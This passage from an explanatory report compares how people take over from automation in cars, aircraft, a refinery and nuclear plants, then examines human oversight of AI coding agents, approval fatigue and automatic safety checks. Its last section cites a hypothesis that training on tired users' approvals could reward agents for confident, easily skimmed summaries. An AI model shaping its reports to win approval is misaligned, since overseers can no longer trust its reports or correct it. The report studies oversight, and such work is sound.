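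The San Antonio crash is easier to interpret. The driver owned the car, had used it for almost 12,000 miles and was only about 5 mph over the limit. Police saw no signs of intoxication, though they took no blood sample. The monitoring camera's photograph shows one of his eyes closed and the other half open. This might suggest drowsiness, but according to the gaze data he was looking at the screen at that moment, and lowered eyes can look closed. The driver of the other car, a Honda, had about four times the legal level of alcohol in his blood, which may be why he had stopped in the middle lane.

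### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain went to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls, and about eight minutes later ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The French air accident bureau, BEA, published its final report in 2012, after search teams recovered the flight recorders from the sea floor.

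| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Aircraft and instruments | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Automatic thrust also disconnects; one displayed speed drops from about 275 to 60 knots | One copilot takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 11 s | The nose is rising, to 11 degrees within ten seconds | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds, and soon asks him to descend |
| 31 s | The left-hand speed display is correct again, at 223 knots | The flying pilot has lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft is still climbing |
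| 46 s | The stall warning starts to sound continuously | He selects full thrust and pulls the nose up again |
| 1 min 37 s | The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute | The captain returns |
| About 2 min 15 s | The stall warning, which had stopped, sounds again | The flying pilot has just pushed the nose down |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea | |

The aircraft had been in steady flight and could still be flown without the speed readings. If the copilots had kept roughly the same nose angle and thrust, it would have continued much as before. Airlines have a procedure for unreliable airspeed based on this principle, but according to the BEA, the crew did not connect the loss of the readings with the procedure. The pilot's first inputs put the aircraft into a climb, which slowed it, and neither copilot recognised that it was approaching a stall.

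The flight computers of an A330 normally override commands that would stall the aircraft. When the speed measurements disagreed, the computers also switched to a mode without this protection. The copilots therefore took over an aircraft that was easier to stall than usual, when they did not know their speed.

The stall warning then became misleading. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds and stopped just after the captain came in, although the aircraft was deep in the stall. The nose was pointing so far above the direction of travel that the computers rejected the speed measurements as invalid, which disabled the warning. When the pilot finally, and correctly, pushed the nose down, the measurements became valid and the warning returned. To the crew, lowering the nose would have seemed to cause the problem.

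The captain returned about two minutes and 45 seconds before the end, more time than any driver gets. But he had missed the climb, the warning stopped within seconds of his arrival, and both copilots said they had no valid displays. He had to work out what had happened in the previous minute and a half from instruments his colleagues no longer trusted. Startle may explain the abrupt first inputs, but it doesn't last long enough to explain the crew's actions over the full four minutes.

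The copilots' initial mistake was less unusual than it looks in an accident report. When Landman and colleagues surprised airline pilots with a stall in a simulator, most of the pilots also failed to push the nose down first. All the pilots recovered, but their instruments worked and they had practised recoveries that same day.

### Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and disturbed the whole plant. The control-room crew had about five hours to respond before an explosion at 1:23 p.m. They shut down most of the plant but kept running a cracker, a large unit that turns heavy oil into lighter fuels. The outlet valve of one of its vessels had stuck shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing in until it overflowed into the flare system, which burns off waste gas, and broke a corroded pipe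 there. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons exploded. The explosion and fires injured 26 people but killed no one.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, reported in 1997 that the two operators had faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. If they had divided the alarms evenly, each operator would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, judge it and act. Sorting by importance hardly helped, because the designers had given high priority to 87 percent of the alarms in the system.

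The alarm flood alone does not explain the accident, because it came at the end of a long morning. The screens showed individual parts of the process but no overview that let the operators easily compare how much was flowing in and out. With one, they might have noticed that liquid was accumulating even though the valve appeared to be open. As the morning went on, they dealt with the symptoms one after another. A false valve reading hid the fault, a variant of the hidden-fault problem Bainbridge described.

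The operators could also have shut the unit down, a fallback the Air France crew lacked, and they did not need to find the stuck valve to do it. The regulator concluded that people had kept trying to run the unit when they should have stopped it. But stopping a unit is expensive, and operators who believe the next adjustment will restore normal operation have a reason to delay. More time can then make matters worse, because the liquid keeps building up while they work on the wrong problem.

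### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, another Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board when one of the three units that supply the flight computers with data began to send false values. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received a stream of fault messages and false warnings of a stall and excessive speed. About two minutes later, the computers acted on a false reading of the angle between the wings and the airflow and pushed the nose down sharply, throwing people without seat belts against the ceiling. Other software later pushed the nose down in much the same way in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

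The captain was already flying by hand and pulled back on his control stick at once. This had no apparent effect for a moment, then the aircraft responded. It had lost 650 feet. Less than three minutes later it pitched down again, by a smaller amount, and he recovered again. The crew could not clear the faults or tell whether there would be a third dive. They declared an emergency and landed at Learmonth, an airfield in Western Australia, about 50 minutes after the first dive. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously, but nobody died.

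The Australian Transport Safety Bureau, which completed its investigation in 2011, judged the crew's response sound. The crew never found out what was wrong with the aircraft, and investigators needed three years to explain it. But the pilots knew that the nose had dropped, that they could raise it, and where the nearest suitable runway was. They also had reason to distrust the stall and overspeed warnings, because an aircraft in steady flight can't be too slow and too fast at once.

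The Qantas flight differed from Air France 447 in circumstances as well as skill. The Qantas pilots were flying in daylight and mostly clear weather and could see the horizon, while the Air France crew were in cloud at night over the ocean. The false commands to the Qantas aircraft were brief, and it responded normally again within seconds. The Qantas captain had also been flying manually for more than a minute before the first dive. He would have been in a worse position if the computers had pushed the nose down as soon as the autopilot disconnected.

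### How the cases differ

| Case | Time available | Warning | State of the person | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | At most 5.6 s from first detection by the car | 0.2 s before impact | Distracted by a phone | Nobody was watching, and the software suppressed its own warning |
| Xiaomi SU7 (manufacturer's data) | 2 to 4 s from the warning | Obstacle warning | Responded in about 1 s | Too little time to stop |
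| San Antonio | About 12 s | Two alerts to look at the road, none about the obstacle | Distracted by navigation | Glances too short to recognise a stationary car |
| Philadelphia | About 5 s or less | One earlier alert to look at the road | Drunk, probably using a phone | Impairment, speed and a misled monitoring camera |
| Air France 447 | 46 s before the continuous stall warning, over 4 min in all | Clear at first, later misleading | Awake and active, with a false picture | Wrong inputs and no diagnosis of the stall |
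| Milford Haven | About 5 h | 275 alarms in the last 11 min | Overloaded, with a false valve reading | Continued operation with an undiagnosed blockage |
| Qantas 72 | Seconds in each dive | Many, some of them false | Alert and already flying | None by the crew |

Ten more seconds would probably have helped the Xiaomi driver a great deal, since the driver responded promptly and only needed more distance. The San Antonio driver already had as much time as many experiments allow and used almost none of it. He needed to look at the road for longer, or the car needed to detect the Honda. More time would have done little for the Air France crew unless something in the cockpit had also corrected their understanding of what the aircraft was doing.

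The same remedy can also help in one case and do harm in another. A louder or more frequent warning might have alerted the supervisor in Tempe if it had come several seconds earlier. At Milford Haven, it would have added to the flood of alarms. On Air France 447, a loud and correct stall warning sounded for almost a minute without changing what the crew did.

In most of these accidents, the automated system also failed to pass on information it had, or distorted it. Uber's software detected something in the road more than four seconds before it registered the danger. Ford's software recorded a driver repeatedly looking at a screen but still classified him as attentive. Designers can correct such faults without requiring operators to react faster or concentrate for longer.

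### Hindsight, selection and missing counts

An investigator knows from the start that the valve was shut or that the dark shape ahead was a parked Honda. The operator had to pick out that fact at the time from many others that turned out not to matter. Knowing the outcome makes warnings look clearer and mistakes less reasonable than they were. When the NTSB writes that a driver had adequate opportunity to respond, it has measured how long the road was visible but only estimated what an attentive person would have done in that time.

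Drivers' mental states are harder still to establish. Both BlueCruise drivers declined or were unavailable for interviews, and the NTSB inferred overreliance on the automation mainly from their glances, the alerts and their failure to react. People also look at navigation screens when driving by hand. The field studies suggest that the San Antonio driver might have looked at his less often if he had been steering, but a single crash can't show this.

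Recorded data can also be incomplete. In San Antonio, the module that should have stored images of the road and the system's detections saved nothing about the crash. In Philadelphia, the module worked but covered only two seconds before impact, and it did not record whether the driver had turned on the function that adapts the car's speed to the limit. The NTSB had to infer from the car's speed that she had not.

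The most serious limitation is that accident investigations mostly study handovers that failed. Air France 447 is a rare case in which investigators also looked for handovers that had gone well. They examined 13 earlier flights on which A330s or closely related A340s had lost reliable speed readings at cruising altitude. The autopilot disconnected on those flights too, but the crews kept control. This suggests that most crews manage this handover, even though it can go as badly as it did on Air France 447. But 13 flights are too few to establish that the risk is low. If one crew in ten lost control, there would still be about a one in four chance (0.9¹³) that all 13 crews would keep it.

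For cars, even the failures are hard to count, because manufacturers do not always learn of crashes promptly. Since 2021, American manufacturers have had to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within the previous 30 seconds. Ford's cars did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. The company learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the investigators asked about it. By the end of 2025, Ford had reported 35 incidents and Tesla 2,439, about 85 percent of the total for all manufacturers. Tesla learned of most of its crashes from data its cars sent automatically, so much of this difference probably reflects how well each company detects crashes.

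Successful takeovers usually leave no public record. Investigators know about the woman who steered around the Honda in San Antonio only because the next car hit it. The NTSB cites an IIHS comparison of overall crash rates, which avoids this problem. Cars from two manufacturers with Level 2 systems did not crash less often than similar cars with only warnings and emergency braking. The comparison covers cars built between 2013 and 2019, before hands-free systems like BlueCruise were common, and it does not show how often drivers made up for failures of the automation or the automation made up for theirs.

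## How much time rules and design standards allow

Regulators and designers have to decide in advance how much time to allow a person to respond, and their figures range from about four seconds for an airline pilot to half an hour for a nuclear operator. Each figure is based on an assumption about what people can do in that time, which researchers can compare with measurements. The figures also depend on what the machine can do until the person acts.

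### Ten seconds in an automated car

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations (2020). The details below come from *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023), the version in force since January 2023. The Council of the European Union listed the regulation among those due for amendment in June 2026, so some details may have changed.

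When the car reaches or predicts a limit, it issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand. The driver sees a signal and also hears or feels one. The car keeps driving, but any film or game on its own screens stops. Within four seconds, the request must intensify and include something the driver can feel, such as vibration. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car starts a fallback manoeuvre at least ten seconds after the request began. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s².

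At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s², for a total of 524 metres in 19 seconds. For an event the car knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit, the request has to come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. The driver then has at least 19 seconds, if the car keeps its speed until the fallback manoeuvre begins.

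For an unexpected event, the car issues the request as soon as it detects the problem. A car approved for 130 km/h must be able to detect objects at least 150 metres ahead, a distance it covers in 4.2 seconds at that speed, so drivers can't count on ten seconds to avoid an obstacle. The regulation makes the car responsible for the obstacle and requires it to brake as hard as necessary, whether or not the driver has responded. In the experiment by Gold and colleagues, a car that complied with Regulation 157 would itself have had to brake for the crash.

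Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to take control. In the study by Kuehn and colleagues, most drivers who had been playing Tetris took control within that time, but the slower ones had not yet checked the mirror and speedometer. Some drivers would therefore take over within the limit without knowing what was around them. The regulation also stops entertainment only on the car's own screens, so a driver's phone or tablet keeps playing, although handheld devices lengthen takeover times more than most other distractions do.

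The car also has to check that the driver is available. It looks for at least two signs, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. If it does not find them, it warns the driver and issues a takeover request within another 15 seconds. A driver who falls asleep just after giving these signs could therefore sleep for 55 seconds before the fallback manoeuvre begins, while the car covers two kilometres. This is acceptable only if the car can drive itself for that long.

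During a takeover request, the driver can take over by holding the wheel, provided the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for which looking mainly at the road ahead is enough. This is a weak test of whether the driver understands the situation, and a camera can misjudge even where the driver is looking, as in the Philadelphia crash. A more clearly useful requirement is that when the system switches off, the car may not change automatically to a mode that keeps steering or controlling speed. In a Level 3 car, this rules out what happened in some of the Autopilot crashes, where cruise control stayed on without automated steering.

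The regulation makes an exception for severe failures, such as a loss of electrical power or a brake failure. The car may then be unable to meet the other requirements and may start the fallback manoeuvre immediately, so the driver has no guaranteed time to take over. Regulators accept this partly because they expect such failures to be very rare.

A car that cannot change lanes during the fallback manoeuvre stops in its own lane, where vehicles behind can hit it. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two Teslas that stopped in live motorway lanes in October 2025 with driver assistance on. Both were hit from behind, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla blacked out the explanations in its reports to the American regulator, so outsiders can't tell why the cars stopped. Drivers approaching a stationary car have to recognise it as a hazard,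 and both BlueCruise drivers failed to do so at night.

### Newer rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted a broader regulation that also covers cars without a human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It was still a draft at the end of the year, with the provisional number 185. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July. The regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months.

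According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post from a vehicle security company, the new rules separate functions that need a "fallback user", who has to resume control on request, from functions that don't. Before transferring control to a fallback user, the system must check that this person is ready. If nobody is available or the person doesn't respond, the car has to bring itself to a stop. In April 2026, the engineering body SAE proposed guidance under which both kinds of function must aim for a safe stopping place that complies with traffic rules (*ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026).

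The new rules rely less on fixed tests than on a safety case, a manufacturer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe. They also require manufacturers to manage safety systematically and monitor their cars in use, according to the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A manufacturer could use a safety case to fit the time a driver gets to take over to a particular car and road. But outsiders can compare a published minimum, such as ten seconds, with measured takeover times much more easily than they can check an argument in a confidential file.

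A parallel text applies under a separate treaty to which the United States belongs. Adoption under that treaty does not directly bind anyone. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country starts its own process to bring the rules into national law, or can give written notice that it will not.

China has issued two mandatory standards, neither of which was in force at the end of 2026. The standard for Level 2 systems, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and includes driver training requirements (Zhang, *China issues mandatory safety standard for driver-assistance systems*, 2026). It will affect many drivers, since 70 percent of new passenger cars in China had Level 2 systems in the first half of 2026 (Xinhua, *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems*, 2026).

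The other standard, GB 44721-2026, covers Levels 3 and 4 and takes effect on 1 July 2027 (Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026)). Level 3 cars will have to monitor whether the driver is ready to take over (Qazinform's *China releases safety standards for autonomous vehicles*). Under the February draft, a car whose driver ignored a takeover request had to carry out a "minimal risk strategy", which could include moving out of the way of traffic before stopping (Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026)). According to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, the final standard requires these cars to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive person, and sets more detailed technical requirements than the UN rules.

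### Four seconds in a Boeing 737 MAX

An aircraft manufacturer has to show the regulator how serious each possible fault would be, which depends partly on how quickly pilots respond. Guidance from the American regulator, the FAA, on testing autopilot failures allows for a three-second delay in cruise between recognising the fault and acting. This doesn't include the time a pilot needs to notice that something is wrong.

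Boeing relied on a quick response from pilots when it assessed MCAS, the 737 MAX software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS could move the tail by 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. Boeing expected pilots to notice an erroneous movement and reverse it with a switch on the control column. If the problem continued, it expected them to follow a long-established emergency drill and cut power to the motor that moves the tail.

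The transport committee of the US House of Representatives examined this assumption in its 2020 report on the aircraft. Boeing's internal documents gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds and classed the result of a reaction slower than ten seconds as catastrophic. In 2012, one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator. MCAS would move the tail about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees in ten.

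Two 737 MAX crashes, Lion Air in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, killed 346 people. In each case MCAS responded to false readings from a single sensor. The same readings also set off a stall warning, which shook one pilot's control column, and made the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagree. The NTSB pointed out in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the movement of the tail without these other alerts. The fault was therefore much easier to recognise in Boeing's tests.

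The four-second figure also described the response to a single push. MCAS could act again five seconds after a pilot reversed the movement. The Lion Air crew countered it more than 20 times but never cut the power to the motor. They responded to each push without recognising the fault that caused them all. The Ethiopian crew did cut the power, about 35 seconds after MCAS first acted, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail back by hand. They later restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

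The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flying the same aircraft, with a third pilot in the cockpit, managed the fault by cutting the power and reached their destination. The task was therefore possible, but a safety assessment has to consider slower crews as well as typical ones. Four seconds was also optimistic as an average, since the surprised pilots in the stall experiment by Landman and colleagues needed about that long to make any control input, right or wrong.

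Boeing made the aircraft safer mainly by revising the software so that a slow response from the pilots would have less severe consequences. The software now compares two sensors, acts only once for each event and cannot push harder than the pilots can counter with the control column alone.

### Up to half an hour in a nuclear plant

Safety rules for nuclear plants assume that operators do nothing useful for the first minutes after a fault. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the term "grace period" for the time a plant stays safe without human action. Designers must automate any action needed within that time.

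The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 divides the minimum time into time for diagnosis and time for carrying out the action. It allows roughly 5 to 20 minutes for diagnosis, with more time for rarer and more serious events, and adds further time for each control the operators have to use. Several countries use a simpler rule. Germany and Britain expect automatic systems to keep the plant safe for about 30 minutes. Canada requires at least 30 minutes for actions in the control room and an hour for actions elsewhere in the plant, because someone has to get there.

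Operators may act sooner under these rules, and often do, but designers are not allowed to count on it when they show that the plant is safe. A slow crew therefore does little harm during the grace period, whereas in the 737 MAX a few seconds of delay could be fatal. This approach requires more automatic equipment, which has to work reliably and needs maintenance. It is practical partly because a reactor can shut down within seconds and then needs only cooling, while an aircraft has to keep flying.

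Even with half an hour, operators can misdiagnose an accident. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. Emergency pumps started automatically after about two minutes. Within five minutes of the start of the accident, the operators cut back the flow because a misleading water level made them think there was too much water. Nobody stopped the leak for more than two hours, and much of the reactor's core melted.

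The automatic protection had worked until the operators overrode it. A rule against relying on helpful human actions during the first minutes does not, by itself, prevent harmful ones. Designers can add interlocks that stop operators from cancelling the protection too early, but these also keep operators from correcting a protective system that malfunctions.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

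More than 100 alarms sounded in the first minutes at Three Mile Island. A time limit for each response does little to help an operator who has dozens of responses to make at once, so process industries also limit the number of alarms. The best-known limits come from EEMUA 191, a guide that an association of industrial equipment users first published in Britain in 1999, five years after the Milford Haven explosion.

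EEMUA 191 treats an average of one alarm every ten minutes per operator as very likely to be acceptable in steady operation, and one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. After a major disturbance, an operator should be able to manage up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes, while more than 100 is definitely excessive. Ten alarms in ten minutes gives the operator an average of one minute per alarm, including the time needed to fix the problem.

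If the alarms at Milford Haven had been split equally between the two operators, each would have received 125 in ten minutes, more than twelve times the manageable number. The guide also recommends giving high priority to only about 5 percent of alarms, a far smaller share than at Milford Haven.

These limits are rules of thumb based largely on industrial experience, and they count alarms as if each took the same effort. Ten alarms from one failed pump may be easier to handle than three that seem to contradict each other. A plant can also meet the limit by removing alarms, including one that would have revealed an unusual fault. The limits are still useful because engineers can use a plant's records to check whether it meets them before an accident.

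### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as many used in recruitment, credit scoring and education. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Cars and aircraft mostly fall under their own safety laws.

The provider has to enable the people who oversee the system to:

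- understand its abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These duties apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

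The duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported that month.

The Act does not specify how quickly a person must respond, how long a person needs to review an output, how many outputs one person may oversee, or how long a system must remain safe while someone decides. An employee who had to review 2,000 automated assessments in an eight-hour day would have 14.4 seconds for each, even if they could press a stop button at any moment. Whether this counts as effective oversight depends on how courts and regulators interpret the Act's general wording.

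A single response time for all high-risk systems would make little sense, because a system that marks exams leaves reviewers far more time than one that dispatches ambulances. The Act leaves technical detail to standards that the European bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting, including one on human oversight. It is unclear whether that standard will set response times. It could use the method of the nuclear rules without their numbers, requiring each provider to state how long its system stays safe without human action and to show that reviewers can decide within that time.

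### The figures compared

The longest of these times is 450 times the shortest, and people in different occupations don't differ nearly that much. The allowance is long where a machine can keep things safe by itself and short where it can't, so operators tend to get the least time when a late response does the most harm.

| Rule or assumption | Time or rate allowed | Reason for the figure | If nobody acts |
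|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, ordinary request | At least 10 s before the fallback manoeuvre | The driver may have been looking away, and the car can keep driving | The car stops, if necessary in its own lane |
| UN Regulation 157, severe failure | No minimum | The car may be unable to continue | The car may start to stop immediately, as far as it still can |
| Boeing's assessment of MCAS | About 4 s | Trained pilots should recognise and counter an obvious fault | The software kept pushing the nose down |
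| ANSI/ANS-58.8 | Roughly 5 to 20 min for diagnosis, plus time to act | Rarer and more serious events call for more time | Automatic protection keeps the plant safe during this period |
| National rules for nuclear plants | About 30 min | Operators should not have to diagnose a fault in a hurry | Automatic protection keeps the plant safe during this period |
| EEMUA 191 | Up to 10 alarms in the first 10 min after a disturbance | One person can read and answer only so many | Depends on the plant's separate shutdown systems |
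| Article 14 of the AI Act | None stated | The duties are general and depend on the system's risks and use | The Act requires a means of stopping the system, but no automatic stop |

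## AI systems that hand decisions back to people

An AI agent can usually pause until someone answers, so it hardly matters whether that person takes three seconds or ten. The findings on attention, lost awareness and fading skill are more likely to apply to AI agents than those on reaction times, because they concern the person rather than the machine. However, some AI systems work in settings where events continue while the person responds. Physical conditions then limit the time available, as the distance to an obstacle does for a moving vehicle.

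### When a system can wait

When an agent can pause, the pressure on the person comes from backlog, lost context and interruption. Suppose someone starts six agents on separate jobs and comes back from a meeting to find six questions. All six jobs are stalled, so the person has a reason to hurry, even though no street is blocked, as it was when robotaxis waited for remote operators. The person also has to reconstruct what each agent has done, because they did not watch the work. If that takes five minutes per agent and each decision takes one, answering all six questions carefully takes 36 minutes, compared with six minutes if the person skips the reconstruction. Someone who stays at the desk avoids the backlog but has to drop their own work for each question and find their place again afterwards.

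An agent may be able to wait for hours before it sends an email, but that doesn't make the email possible to recall reliably once sent. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that even a short command may affect a live bank or hospital. They also warn against "treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control". Article 14 of the AI Act requires a means of stopping the system, and the same warning applies to it.

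| Task | While the system waits for a person | After a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a private copy of some code | The job stands still | The user restores the earlier version |
| Emailing a customer | The message goes out later | The customer has already read it |
| Trading shares | Prices move | Completed trades usually stand |
| Cutting off a computer during a break-in | The intruder may reach other computers | Staff lose access until someone reconnects it |
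| Choosing a treatment in emergency care | The patient may get worse | The harm may be permanent |
| Firing at an approaching missile | The missile may hit | The target may turn out to be a friendly aircraft |

In trading, losses can grow quickly while people look for the cause of a fault. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. Staff needed about 45 minutes to stop it, and the firm lost more than 460 million dollars. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, staff at one point made things worse by removing new code from the servers where it was working correctly. No AI agent was involved, but an agent with permission to trade could cause the same kind of emergency.

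In network defence, the time available for human review varies widely. The security company CrowdStrike reported that intruders in 2024 took 48 minutes on average to get from the first computer they broke into to another, and 51 seconds in the fastest case. A person could review an agent's proposed response in the average case but hardly in the fastest.

### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides figures on everyday supervision. Anthropic is an AI company that sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. The study measured "turns". A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

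The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Users therefore usually get control back before they can forget what they asked for, but someone who returns to a 45-minute turn has much more to reconstruct.

Claude Code's default settings at the time required users to approve each action, but they could switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 percent. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent.

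Anthropic interprets these figures as a shift from approving actions to actively monitoring the agent as users gain experience. On this reading, new users check each action beforehand and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

The figures also fit a less reassuring explanation. Suppose people interrupt only when automatic approval is on, and then in one turn out of four, however experienced they are. If automatic approval rises from 20 to 40 percent of turns, interruptions rise from

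0.20 × 0.25 = 5% to 0.40 × 0.25 = 10%.

The result in this example is close to what Anthropic measured, although nobody in the example watches more closely than before. The match is only rough because Anthropic counted automatic approval by session and interruptions by turn. Still, the example shows that interruptions could nearly double while total checking falls, because users who approve automatically no longer look at each action.

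Users' reasons for interrupting are also mixed evidence of whether they were following the agent's work. In 32 percent of interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or a correction, which suggests that they were. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and a user can notice a stuck agent without reading its output.

Other results also fit both readings. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones. This could mean that people check least on the tasks where checking matters most, or just that nobody can approve every step of a long job. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period,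 so staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and the difference grew with the complexity of the task. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35 percent of stops. Another 11 percent were to request approval or confirmation before an action.

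Like a robotaxi requesting help, the agent stops only for problems it has detected, so a high rate of questions is weak evidence of how many problems it misses. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

These findings all come from one company's customers, and mostly from programming, where people can run the result to see whether it works. The company used its own model to classify the reasons, task complexity and human involvement, and found that the model sometimes labelled work as having human involvement when it had none. The comparison by experience covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Those who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day, so they were unusually heavy users and may have differed from the others from the start.

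The study classed only 0.8 percent of actions as irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions in its sample of almost a million. If someone carelessly approves one of them, it can't be undone.

### Approval fatigue

When an agent asks permission for every command, each request is a small handover to the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's requests and describes how people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97 percent. By then, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all such requests.

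Approval may have become a formality, as Resilient Cyber concludes, but the 93 percent approval rate can't establish that. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused every dangerous request and no others would approve 99.9 percent. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they evidently read some of what it shows them. But a plan leaves much more room for disagreement than a routine command, so users would be expected to reject plans more often.

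Planting a dangerous request is a better test because the experimenters know the right answer. For a coding study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The share who refused fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

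The decline resembles the vigilance decrement, but it is the smaller part of the problem, because testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Many probably never read the requests carefully or did not recognise the commands as dangerous, and a break would not help with either. Some of the decline may also reflect which testers continued, since those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker and less careful from the beginning.

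The testers had no files of their own to lose, so people probably take more care with their own work than the testers did. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change: it was replacing most requests with an automatic check. The check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It missed only six of the 143 commands that people refused, so adding the testers' judgement would have raised the total to 943.

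After its automatic check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. As in the division of work that Bainbridge described, the user then takes over a session they may not have been following, just after the agent has repeatedly tried actions that looked risky.

### Does oversight weaken the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to agents and extend it in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer".

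They argue that someone using an agent is trying to get a job done while also being supposed to judge whether each action is correct and safe. The agent produces more plans, commands and explanations than anyone can read, so the user falls back on quick impressions. The user also gets less practice at the work itself and becomes a worse judge of it. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers often train models on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training could reward agents for confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would weaken oversight further.

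The claim about quick impressions has good support, including from the planted commands, but there is less evidence that people lose ability over time. Some of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from people who showed weaker connectivity between brain regions when they used AI to write essays. Someone who lets a chatbot write an essay is not necessarily overseeing it, and brain activity during a task does not show what the person could do unaided a month later. Such studies could show that using AI erodes skill, but not that overseeing it does.

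To separate the two, researchers could assign people to do a job by hand, to oversee an agent doing it, or to use the agent without checking its work. After some months, all three groups would look for planted errors in the same material. If the overseers did worse than those who worked by hand but better than those who never checked, oversight would be slowing the loss of skill, not causing it. The training loop would need a separate test, and Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility.

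They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This makes it plausible that overseeing an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that people get worse at it. The experienced users who interrupted Claude Code more often may have been adapting successfully.

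Mitchell and colleagues draw on Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, for evidence of what overseers actually do. Passi is an author of both papers, so the interview study is not independent support for the argument. The researchers worked at Microsoft, as did 12 of the 17 developers they interviewed in July and August 2025.

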